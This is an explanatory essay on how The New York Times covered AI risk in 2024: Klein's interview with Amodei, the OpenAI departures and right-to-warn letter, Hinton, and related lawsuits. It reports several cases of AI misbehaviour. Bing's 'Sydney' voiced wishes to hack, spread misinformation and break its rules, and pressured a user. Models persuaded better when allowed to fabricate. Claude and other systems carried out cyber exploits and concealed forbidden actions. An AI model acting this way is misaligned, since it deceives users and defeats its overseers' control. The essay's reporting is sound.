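# The New York Times and AI risk in 2024: Amodei, the OpenAI insiders and Hinton's Nobel Prize

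## How the Times was covering AI risk before April 2024

In 2024 The New York Times published several warnings about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) from people who had helped to build it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gave a long interview to the Times podcast host Ezra Klein in April. In June the technology columnist Kevin Roose reported the complaints of current and former employees of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In October the paper covered the award of the Nobel Prize in Physics to Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who had left Google the year before and had called AI a threat to humanity. They shared a central concern that companies are racing to build systems that may surpass human abilities, and that nobody yet knows how to control such systems. Regular readers of the Times had already read about most of these people, and most of their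 arguments, during 2023.

### The newsroom, Opinion and Hard Fork

The Times runs its newsroom and its Opinion section as separate departments, and the head of each answers to the publisher. Cade Metz, who has covered AI for many years, is a newsroom reporter. Reporters there describe what people did and said, ask the companies involved for comment and leave out their own views. Roose also works in the newsroom, but as a columnist he may write in the first person and draw conclusions. He writes ordinary news reports too, so readers have to check which kind of article they are reading.

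Klein joined the Times in 2020 and works for Opinion, where staff may argue for policies. He hosts The Ezra Klein Show and writes columns. In 2023, well before he interviewed Amodei, Klein told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, that Congress could slow AI down by setting standards that products must meet before release. One possible standard involved interpretability, the research that tries to work out what happens inside a trained model. Klein thought a strict enough interpretability requirement would rule out every major system then on sale. He doubted that outside auditors understood the models well enough to certify them, and he was not yet convinced that the next generation of language models would bring a big jump.

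Hard Fork is a weekly Times podcast that Roose hosts with Casey Newton, an independent journalist who runs the technology newsletter Platformer. They interview guests, joke and speculate, and Newton brings in his reporting for Platformer. A forecast on either podcast is the speaker's opinion. Producers can check the facts in it, but not whether it will come true.

### From Sydney to the extinction statement

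In early February 2023 Microsoft gave a limited group of users a new version of its Bing search engine, with a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's technology. Roose wrote that the new Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. A week later he took that back in *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled* (2023). He recalled in The Ringer's *Bing Chatbot Gone Wild* (2023) that he had talked with the chatbot on the evening of 14 February for about two hours and 10,000 words. The Times published the whole transcript. The chatbot called itself Sydney. According to Roose's column, it described fantasies of hacking computers and spreading misinformation, and produced messages about wanting to break its makers' rules and become human. It then told Roose it loved him and urged him to leave his wife.

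Roose wrote that he no longer thought factual errors were the biggest problem with such models. He now worried that they would learn to influence the people using them. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *NYT’s Kevin Roose receives disturbing chat from Bing ChatGPT; Microsoft announces changes* (2023) reproduces the passage.

The story made the front page. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Roose that such behaviour "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, found reason to doubt this in a complaint that a user in India had posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 about abusive replies from a chatbot called Sydney. Fortune, which published the article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, but Microsoft confirmed that it had begun testing a chat feature under that codename in India in late 2020.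 After the Times story, Microsoft blamed very long sessions for confusing the model and capped the number of exchanges.

The transcript is good evidence that Microsoft had released a product whose behaviour it could not predict, but weak evidence that the chatbot wanted anything. A language model generates a likely continuation of the text so far, and Roose had steered the conversation towards its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the hidden part of a personality. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, read the same log as improvised theatre, in which the model plays along with its partner. That reading explains the chatbot's declarations of love without assuming it had feelings. Roose's worry about influence still applies, since a model can sway a user without any wishes of its own.

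Metz's interview with Hinton appeared on 1 May. Hinton had worked at Google for about a decade, and his early work on neural networks, the layered mathematical systems that underlie today's chatbots, had made him one of the best-known figures in the field. He told Metz he used to think that machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away", but no longer did. Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ wins Nobel Prize for work he fears threatens humanity* quotes these words from the interview. He changed his mind because of the speed of progress, as he had not expected to see text like ChatGPT's in his lifetime. His revised forecast was an expert's judgment and did not rest on an experiment. On the day the story came out, Hinton disputed part of it on Twitter, writing that Metz had implied he left Google in order to criticise it. He said he had left so that he could speak about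 the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly.

Four weeks later, on 30 May, Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed a 22-word statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from A.I. should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton signed, as did the heads of three leading AI companies: Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta and had shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had not signed by that day.

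An open letter in March had called for a six-month pause in developing the largest models. It drew more than 1,000 signatures, but few from the leading companies. The May statement proposed no particular measure. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the centre, told Roose that it was kept brief to unite experts who disagreed about remedies. It is so brief that it gives no mechanism, probability or date. Roose noted that researchers who expect large-scale disruption sometimes do not explain how it would happen, and that sceptics thought the technology too immature to pose an existential threat.

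Other critics distrusted the signatories' motives. Klein summarised their case for 80,000 Hours, saying that people who talk of world-destroying superintelligence feed, knowingly or not, a cycle of hype that sends money to a few companies and draws attention away from biased and misleading systems already in use. The signatures cannot settle that argument, because a chief executive who believed the warning would sign it, but one who wanted the publicity might too. Hinton's signature is harder to explain as a bid for publicity, because he had just given up his job.

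Roose's report also introduced the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which recurs in everything that followed. AGI is a system that can do any mental task a human can. Definitions vary even within the Times, and Roose's report used a looser one, a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide variety of tasks. Many who expect AGI soon base that view on scaling laws, which are observed regularities linking a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power its makers use. Typically, each tenfold increase in computing power cuts the model's prediction error by about the same percentage. Scaling laws are trends, not laws of nature, and they cannot be used to predict which abilities will come with the lower error. Another term, p(doom), began as something of a joke and means a person's estimate of the probability that advanced AI destroys or catastrophically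 harms humanity. People who give a figure often have different outcomes and periods in mind, so two figures may not be comparable.

### Altman's firing and the Times lawsuit

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered him a job. He returned as chief executive within five days, with a mostly new board. Roose and Newton had interviewed Altman for Hard Fork two days before the dismissal, and they released the interview during the crisis.

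Many people saw the firing as a revolt over safety. Two of the four directors who voted for it, Ilya Sutskever and Adam D'Angelo, had signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, as had Altman, so the two sides split despite a shared fear of extinction. The Times reported that Altman had clashed with a third director, Helen Toner, over a research paper she had co-written, which compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. But a review by the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concerns about product safety, had caused the dismissal. OpenAI released only a summary of that review. What the board knew remained unclear into 2024, when several safety researchers left the company.

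On 27 December 2023 the Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in federal court in Manhattan, alleging that the companies had used millions of its articles to train their models. Times reporters who write about either company normally disclose the suit in a sentence, often in parentheses, and Roose and Newton do so aloud on Hard Fork.

The case is still undecided. Judge Sidney Stein narrowed it in March 2025 but refused to dismiss it (Allyn, 2025, *Judge allows 'New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI to go forward*). In July 2026 the Times and 16 other media organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI for withholding evidence, according to *New York Times and other publishers ask court to penalize OpenAI* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). On 4 September all sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

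According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), OpenAI contends that training on public text is fair use, the exception in American copyright law for uses that transform the original, and cites two California rulings in favour of AI companies. The Times answers that OpenAI and Microsoft built commercial substitutes for its journalism, and that the California plaintiffs had not shown such competition. The Justice Department filed a brief on OpenAI's side. The parties also dispute the scale of the copying. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*, OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs, while the publishers counted 10.8 million articles taken. Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026) reported that the parties were still waiting for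 a ruling in early November. A trial could follow in 2027.

This gives the Times a financial interest in one of the companies it covers, which readers of its 2024 stories about OpenAI should know. But that interest does not explain the paper's attention to AI risk. The Sydney column, the Hinton interview and the report on the extinction statement all appeared at least six months before the suit, although the Times says it first raised its copyright concerns with the two companies in April 2023. The Times is also not unusual in having a stake. Axios discloses in its article on the case that it has a licensing agreement with OpenAI.

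### What researchers have measured

Existential risk was a minor theme in the press as a whole. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, collected English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to find articles that reported harms and sort the harms by type. Of the 16,312 articles that reported harms, 7.24% raised existential risk. In North America the share was 6.7%, compared with 50.9% for societal risks such as lost jobs and political deception. The sorting was rough, averaging 0.60 against human labels on a scale where 1 is perfect, though the researchers kept only the categories in which GPT-4o caught at least 70% of the cases people had marked. They also lost most articles behind paywalls, which seriously limits what the study can show about the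 Times.

The same three researchers got better agreement with human labels, 0.90, in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), which covers six countries over the same period. Its American sample has 7,893 articles, 366 of them from the Times website. Socioeconomic and environmental harms appear in 37.3% of the American articles, malicious use in 31.1%, and the failures and limits of AI systems in 20.0%. That last category includes both human extinction and chatbots whose guardrails break easily, so it is not a count of warnings about existential risk. Neither study reports its results for the Times separately.

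The tone of AI coverage darkened after OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 5,846 articles from the six months on either side of the launch and finds that the share of language about warnings roughly tripled. For *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), researchers in Málaga scored 1,682 headlines from ten newspapers on an index of "AI anxiety", designed to catch wording that presents AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of people. The number of headlines grew fivefold after the launch. The index rose by 61% in the regional papers but fell by about 7% in the five national ones, which included the Times.

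João Magalhães and Rik Smit examined AI coverage in the Times, a Dutch daily and a Brazilian daily from June 2020 to September 2023. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises their results. Comparisons of AI with nuclear weapons, like the one in the extinction statement, were common in all three newspapers. Magalhães complains that by treating AI as inevitable, journalists served the interests of the big technology companies and left too little space for people who oppose how those companies develop and release it.

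The closest look at the Times's AI coverage just before the Amodei interview is *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024), which analysed a sample of articles from January to March 2024. It found that 67% of the people quoted worked in the commercial technology industry, while 3.5% of the people mentioned came from civil society organisations. Barakat does not give the number of articles, and a count of sources cannot show whether the reporting was wrong. But the finding is consistent with the stories of 2023, in which nearly everyone raising the alarm was building the technology or had recently stopped. Barakat also noticed that the coverage tended to cast some actors as heroes and others as villains, and she listed Anthropic and OpenAI as one such pair.

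## Ezra Klein's interview with Dario Amodei, April 2024

Amodei was typical of the sources Barakat counted, since his company sold the technology he was warning about. He had led the team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, then left to co-found Anthropic, which had recently released Claude 3. Many people considered it the strongest model available. Klein interviewed him in *What if Dario Amodei Is Right About A.I.?*, the 12 April 2024 episode of The Ezra Klein Show. A blog has reposted the transcript as *KleinAmpdei Transcript Truncated*.

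Klein told listeners that he wanted to answer for himself whether Amodei was right, and what it would mean if he was. By the end, he said only that there was some chance Amodei was right.

### The curve

Amodei's case rests on scaling laws, and Klein began by cautioning that these are observations drawn from a few years of data. Amodei believed that models' abilities were growing exponentially, and he expected systems that sound like science fiction within two to five years.

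Klein used Covid to show why people misjudge this kind of growth. If cases start at one and double every three days, there are 1,024 after 30 days, and someone watching for that first month would see nothing alarming. But there are about a million cases after 60 days and about a billion after 90.

The comparison with a virus is loose because AI companies have to pay for every increase in computing power. The growth Amodei described was exponential largely because companies kept multiplying their spending. He said the models of 2024 used roughly 100,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1, which OpenAI built in 2018, and cost around $100 million each to train. Models already in training would cost closer to $1 billion, and he expected the cost to reach $5 to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Klein said these costs would shut out everyone except giant companies and their partners, and Amodei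 basically agreed.

Amodei openly said he was assuming "by induction" that the trend would continue, because it had held for several years. He was more confident in the trend than in any forecast of how the public would react to it. Through 2021 and 2022, the leading companies kept improving their models, but few people noticed until ChatGPT came out. Amodei disliked the term AGI for a related reason. He had once pictured AGI as a single point that developers would reach, but now compared it to Chicago, because travellers who arrive there stop talking about the city and start asking which street they want.

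### Agents

Klein asked when he could tell an AI that his son was turning five and loved dragons, and have it plan the party, order the cake and send the invitations. Amodei thought that "not all that much" stood in the way. He thought developers needed somewhat larger models, some work on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results), and better ways to keep an agent safe and under control.

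Amodei wanted larger models because errors accumulate over the steps of a task. A junior programmer's task, or organizing a birthday party, can take 20 or 30 steps. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete 30 steps without a mistake about 97% of the time. At 95% per step, the figure falls to about 21%. A modest gain in accuracy can therefore make a useless agent useful, which helps explain why steady progress can look sudden from outside.

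The calculation holds only if mistakes are independent and the agent never catches one. Coding agents often can catch mistakes, because faulty code tends to fail when it runs. Klein said he could believe in superhuman coding because the feedback is so quick, but planning a good party depends on knowing the children, the prices and how much stress the parents can take. Amodei agreed that coding agents would advance substantially faster than agents that deal with people.

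Amodei estimated one to four more generations of models, with a new one every four to eight months. He converted that to 3 to 24 months, although his figures work out to 4 to 32 months.

### The persuasion study

Persuasion was the only danger in the interview for which Amodei had an experiment to describe. Anthropic had published *Measuring model persuasiveness* three days before the episode. The researchers chose 28 topics on which people were unlikely to have fixed views, such as content moderation and the ethics of space exploration. They wrote two opposing claims on each topic, 56 in all, and asked three people per claim to argue for it in about 250 words, with a bonus for the most persuasive writer. Claude models wrote arguments of the same length under four prompts, one of which let the model invent facts and sources. Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument,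 and rated their support again. There were 3,832 participants, and three people rated each argument.

The human-written arguments changed readers' opinions most, but not by a statistically significant margin over those of Claude 3 Opus, the largest Claude 3 model. Within each class of model, newer versions were more persuasive than older ones. As a control, the researchers showed people arguments against plain facts, such as the freezing point of water, and these barely changed opinions. Most readers in the main study shifted by one point or not at all, so even the human-written arguments had a small effect. The people who wrote them were not experts in persuasion.

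Klein singled out the result on deception, saying that the model did best when it was free to make things up and that it then beat the humans. Amodei, speaking from memory, agreed that it had, slightly. In the published write-up, Anthropic ranks the deceptive prompt as the most persuasive overall but does not say that it beat the human writers. Amodei worried that people use good grammar and clear expression as rough signs of accuracy, and that a model writes just as well when it is wrong.

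Klein's main objection was that a single 250-word essay leaves out everything that will make AI persuasion new. No political campaign can afford to have a person talk at length with every voter, but an AI system could do that, drawing on each voter's search history and trying different characters until one worked. Amodei agreed completely, and Anthropic lists the single exchange among the study's limits. This limit suggests the experiment understated how persuasive such systems could be, though it may also have overstated it, because participants sometimes report a change of mind to please the researchers and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

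Anthropic bans the use of its models for campaigning and lobbying. Amodei pointed out that it could not impose the ban on other companies or on foreign governments. He hoped AI might also strengthen people's scepticism, but had no clear idea how.

### The safety levels

Anthropic addressed dangers like these in its responsible scaling policy (RSP), which Amodei called a "plan". The policy, which the company published in September 2023, ties safety measures and possible pauses to what a model proves able to do. Its tiers, called AI safety levels (ASLs), are modeled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous viruses.

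Amodei placed the models of April 2024 at ASL-2. A model would trigger ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of a biological attack compared with using Google, or if it could help with certain destructive cyberattacks. Anthropic was still refining the test. As an illustration he suggested a model that accounted for 20% of the total risk of biological attack, or one that raised the risk by 20%. (These are close but not identical, since a 20% share of the total is a 25% increase.)

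ASL-4, which was more vaguely defined, would cover models that gave a state such as North Korea, China or Russia a substantial military advantage, and models that were close to being able to copy themselves and survive "in the wild". Amodei placed it about one step below truly existential dangers, and thought governments might need to help manage the technology at that point.

The levels had a political purpose too. Amodei did not think anyone could persuade a trillion-dollar company or a general to hold back because of a line on a graph. But he thought that if tests showed in 2025 that a model could help to make a bioweapon, most people would want it kept off the market, and a coalition for restraint might form around that danger. He admitted that there was no direct, hard evidence of it in 2024. When he cited the world wars as times when industry had yielded to the state, Klein replied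 that these examples, and Covid, had all involved millions of deaths. Amodei hoped that people could "learn bloodlessly", from a demonstration alarming enough to convince them.

That has mostly not happened. Explaining its rewrite of the policy in February, Anthropic (2026) conceded that using its thresholds to build consensus had some limited effect but otherwise "did not play out in practice". Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, so Anthropic did not have the clear demonstration Amodei had counted on.

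Amodei was more accurate in predicting that companies would adopt such policies first and that governments would then feel able to regulate. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks, and California, New York and the European Union have since moved to require developers to publish them.

### Klein's objections

Klein complained that chatbots are perfect bullshitters in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. Frankfurt wrote that a liar knows the truth and works against it, while a bullshitter does not care about it. Amodei answered that researchers had sometimes found signals inside a model that showed whether it was producing something true or false. Developers might use these signals to catch falsehoods or to train models better.

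Klein was not reassured, saying that the celebrated results in interpretability came from toy models. It was as if researchers could perhaps understand an inchworm, he said, while companies were building a superintelligence. Amodei replied that researchers could now characterise models from about six months earlier. He shared the worry that interpretability research was moving too slowly, but said that Anthropic had to keep up with the market.

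The gap remains. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December that Anthropic's team had shifted away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how models work. It now favours research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors that inspect a model's internal activity, similar in spirit to the signals Amodei described. Lindsey wrote that these monitors were increasingly needed because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Smith and colleagues (2025) had reported a similar shift at Google DeepMind a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Klein's 2024 doubts have held up well, although even a partial view inside a model can help catch misbehaviour.

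Klein also objected to the logic of the race. Anthropic had argued that it must build powerful models to learn how to make them safe. Then everyone began building them, and each company and country could always find a reason to keep going. Amodei accepted nearly all of this. He said that safety research does need large models and that someone less careful would continue if Anthropic stopped, but that the competition was still harmful. He did not have the answer, though he thought a one-year pause in 2027 was probably feasible. Ten years would be really hard, he thought, because other countries would build the models anyway and the economic pressure would be immense.

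The sharpest exchange was about who should control powerful AI. Amodei said he was uncomfortable with the power his company might come to hold, which could exceed that of the social media companies. When people asked what he would do with AGI once he had built it, he wondered if they thought they were talking to a king. Klein had heard similar things from the heads of most AI companies, and they reminded him of St Augustine's prayer for chastity, "but not yet". He thought these executives were promising to give up power later, when the money and their own fame would be greater. Amazon had just invested $2.75 billion in Anthropic, he said, and would not want that stake nationalised. He also cited Altman's quick return to OpenAI as proof that an off switch fails when someone tries to press it. He knew of no case in which a private industry had built something so powerful and then handed it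 to the public.

Amodei told Klein that he was right to be sceptical. He suggested that at ASL-4 companies might hand over the most dangerous capabilities "without fully turning off the commercial tap", though he did not know what that would look like. Klein asked whether the government should build its own models to understand what it regulates. Amodei thought some governments would, but saw practical difficulties, such as public-sector hiring rules. He was more confident that officials should use and adapt the companies' models. That would teach them about the technology but leave the companies in charge of it, so it does not answer Klein's objection.

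Amodei said nobody had measured well enough whether AI saves more energy than it uses. On copyright, he made the same fair-use argument that OpenAI makes against the Times.

### How the forecasts turned out

Agents arrived roughly when Amodei predicted. In February 2026, 22 months after the interview, Anthropic wrote that models browse the web, run code, use computers and take multi-step actions on their own. It gave no success rates, so the statement does not show that an agent can plan a child's party unsupervised. Controlling AI systems has proved harder. Lindsey lists cyber exploits that Claude and other AI systems directed at real people and systems, and attempts to cover up forbidden actions.

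The forecast about training costs is hard to check because companies seldom publish what it cost to train a single model. Anthropic treats the figure as confidential, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists it among the details that outside reviewers may not disclose.

Amodei said that ASL-3 "could easily happen this year or next year". Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections with the release of Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*). The protections include filters that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, the company had not determined that Opus 4 needed them and was acting as a precaution. The safeguards arrived within the period Amodei gave, but it remains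 uncertain whether the model was as dangerous as his definition of ASL-3 required.

He gave a range of 2025 to 2028 for ASL-4, but it may never be clear whether he was right. Anthropic had originally committed to defining the tests for each level by the time it had models at the level below. It dropped that commitment in March 2025, two months before it activated ASL-3, and since February 2026 it has used the levels only to describe protections already in place. One of its later thresholds, a model that substantially helps a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction, is close to what Amodei described. Another is a model that can fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) judged in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI researcher threshold, but said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

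### Pauses and shareholders

The February rewrite also removed Anthropic's requirement to pause training if its safety procedures fall behind. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that it "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that case. Anthropic reasoned that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* quotes a statement in which the company cited "heightened competition".

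The version in force since July 2026 commits Anthropic to delay development in two situations, both involving models powerful enough to replace its research staff or sharply speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must wait until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it loses that lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it must wait until it matches them. In a close race with a careless rival, the case that worried Klein, Anthropic promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

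The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders regard this as a broken commitment. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one critic recalled Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound the company. Anthropic's argument about competitors may be correct, but Amodei had already made it to Klein in 2024, while presenting the policy as a way to decide when to slow down.

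On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed the general release of its next model. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that the company wanted time to strengthen its safeguards against unauthorised hacking, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January. Amodei also urged the federal government to provide for pauses in training. In 2024 he had doubted that any regulation could slow AI down much, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the size of the risk depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back.

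Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had listed on the stock market earlier that month and that its shares rose on the news of the delay. This counts a little against Klein's view that investors would resist restraint. But the delay was only six weeks, and shareholders may have expected a safer product to be worth more. Klein had in mind a much larger sacrifice, a company giving up control of its most valuable technology. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a public purpose against shareholders' returns, but the listing gives many more people a financial stake in the company keeping control of that technology.

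## The OpenAI departures, the June letter and Hard Fork

OpenAI pays its staff partly in equity, so they, like investors, have money in the company. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened to take that equity back from people who left without promising never to criticise it. The public learned of this because the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused to make that promise.

### The resignations

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance and to forecast AI progress. He told Roose, in the June report republished by the NZ Herald, that he had urged Altman in 2023 to "pivot to safety" and spend more on guarding against AI's risks. According to Kokotajlo, Altman said he agreed, but not much changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024, telling his team that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

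Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike followed in May. They had led the superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July 2023 to prevent existential risks from far more advanced AI systems. Sutskever had been absent since Altman's return as chief executive, the Sun Journal reported, and OpenAI announced his resignation the day after it launched its GPT-4o model. OpenAI then moved the team's members to other parts of the company. Leike wrote in public posts that "safety culture and processes have taken a back seat to shiny products".

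Outsiders could not check that complaint at the time, but some evidence for it has since come out. OpenAI had publicly promised the superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz investigated the promise for an April 2026 New Yorker article on Altman, and Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #16* quotes their findings. Four people who had worked on the team or closely with it said the real share was between 1% and 2%. One researcher said most of this was on the company's oldest machines, with the worst chips. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic. OpenAI disputes that it kept the better hardware for products that made money.

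### The exit agreement

Kokotajlo did not mention the equity when he announced his departure. On 11 May he wrote in a LessWrong comment that he had declined to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, and that the equity he stood to lose was about 85% of his family's net worth. He told Roose it was worth roughly $1.7 million. On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper published the terms of the agreement in Vox. The fullest timeline of these weeks is AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. AIWI is not neutral, since it supports whistleblowers at AI companies and Kokotajlo is a member of one of its campaigns.

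OpenAI gave departing employees a contract that put at risk their vested equity, meaning the equity they had already earned. The contract barred them from criticising the company (a nondisparagement agreement) or revealing that the contract existed. Kokotajlo understood from the paperwork that he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused to sign. People who signed and later broke the terms could also lose theirs.

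Piper later said that OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the Vox article. The next day Altman wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed not to have known about the provision, but Vox then reported that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on it. OpenAI removed the provision from its standard paperwork and released former employees from it, except where the promise not to disparage was mutual. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

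Some releases were firmer than others. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, a roundup from June 2024, reproduces some of the emails. In one, OpenAI wrote only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than cancelling it. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, received an outright release from the nondisparagement clause but at first told nobody, because he thought he was still forbidden to disclose that the clause had existed.

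OpenAI had other ways to pressure former staff. Its shares did not trade publicly, so people could sell only when the company allowed it. CNBC found at least two sales that capped former employees at $2 million of equity and current employees at $10 million. Beth Barnes, who had signed the exit agreement and now worked at the AI evaluator METR, said fear of losing money had never affected her decisions. In her experience, ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to discourage criticism, as did the informal ways a company can make life harder for critics and their colleagues. If she is right, dropping the nondisparagement clause solved only a small part of the problem.

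### The letter of 4 June

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024) tried to address the rest. Thirteen people signed it, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Seven gave their names: Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler, all formerly of OpenAI; Ramana Kumar, formerly of DeepMind; and Neel Nanda, who was still there. Of the six anonymous signatories, four still worked at OpenAI. Roose's report mentions nine OpenAI insiders, which would fit the five named people plus the four current employees, though he does not explain the figure. Hinton, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

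The signatories asked for a right to warn, meaning that staff should be free to raise concerns about risk without retaliation. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mainly protects people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they worried about were not yet regulated. An employee who thought a model might help someone make a weapon could have nothing illegal to report. AI companies also knew far more about their systems than governments did, and had only weak duties to share what they knew.

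Under the first of the letter's four principles, companies would not forbid criticism about risk or punish it by interfering with vested equity. Under the second, they would set up an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation. Under the third, they would support a culture of open criticism and also let staff speak to the public, as long as staff protect trade secrets. Under the fourth, they would not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Staff should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists, but should otherwise stay free to go to the public.

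Roose's report appeared the same day under the headline *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance*. He quoted Saunders complaining of an attitude of releasing things and fixing them afterwards. Roose also wrote that some of the former employees had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose critics accuse it of promoting doomsday scenarios. A spokeswoman for OpenAI said the company was proud of its safety record, agreed that rigorous debate was crucial, and had an anonymous hotline for employees.

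Kokotajlo told Roose there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2027. In his previous job he had expected it around 2050, but the speed of progress changed his mind. He put his p(doom) at 70%. He gave no calculation for either number, and a single outcome cannot prove a 50% forecast wrong. Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. That November he said progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and gave a date of around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty.

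On 7 June Kokotajlo gave one of his first public interviews to Roose and Newton, in Hard Fork's *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* (2024). He explained why he had risked almost $2 million to warn about what he called OpenAI's reckless culture. Roose had reported the story, while Newton had already published a sceptical column about it. Both articles appear in the episode's notes as recommended reading.

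### The India test

Roose's report contained one specific, checkable charge. Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The two companies' joint deployment safety board was supposed to review new models for major risks before release, but Kokotajlo had heard that Microsoft ran the test without the board's approval. He said the board then learned of the test through reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider launch.

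This was second-hand, and Microsoft denied it. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, told Roose that the India tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. He said Microsoft first released GPT-4 technology in early 2023, after a predecessor to the safety board had approved it. The mention of a predecessor is a little odd, because Microsoft wrote in an account of its safety practices that it and OpenAI had established the board's processes in 2021.

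Kokotajlo was right about the model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* says that Microsoft has since confirmed testing GPT-4 on Bing in India. This contradicts what Shaw told the Times. It doesn't necessarily contradict Microsoft's 2023 statement to Semafor that its Indian tests began with "earlier models", since the company could have changed the model later.

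It is less clear when Microsoft corrected itself. Madhyamam, an Indian news outlet, says the confirmation came after The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation, which would mean that the denial stood for almost two years. The NZ Herald's republished copy of Roose's report still carries the denial without a correction, but it might not include later changes by the Times. The confirmation may have come earlier than Madhyamam says.

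The claim about the safety board also has better support than it did in 2024. Farrow and Marantz reported that Microsoft had gone ahead without completing a required safety review. Hilton, who was at OpenAI at the time, told them the breach "just was kind of completely ignored". Kokotajlo is still the main source for the claim that the board allowed the wider launch, which led to Roose's conversation with Sydney.

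Some people at Microsoft would defend testing on the public. A vice president, Yusuf Mehdi, told Axios in 2023 that "you have to get it out and test it with people". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes the remark and argues that companies should keep products in the lab until they are fully tested and safe. Mehdi has a point, because some faults appear only when large numbers of people use a system, but that does not justify skipping a review that the companies had set up themselves.

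### Was Altman's firing about safety?

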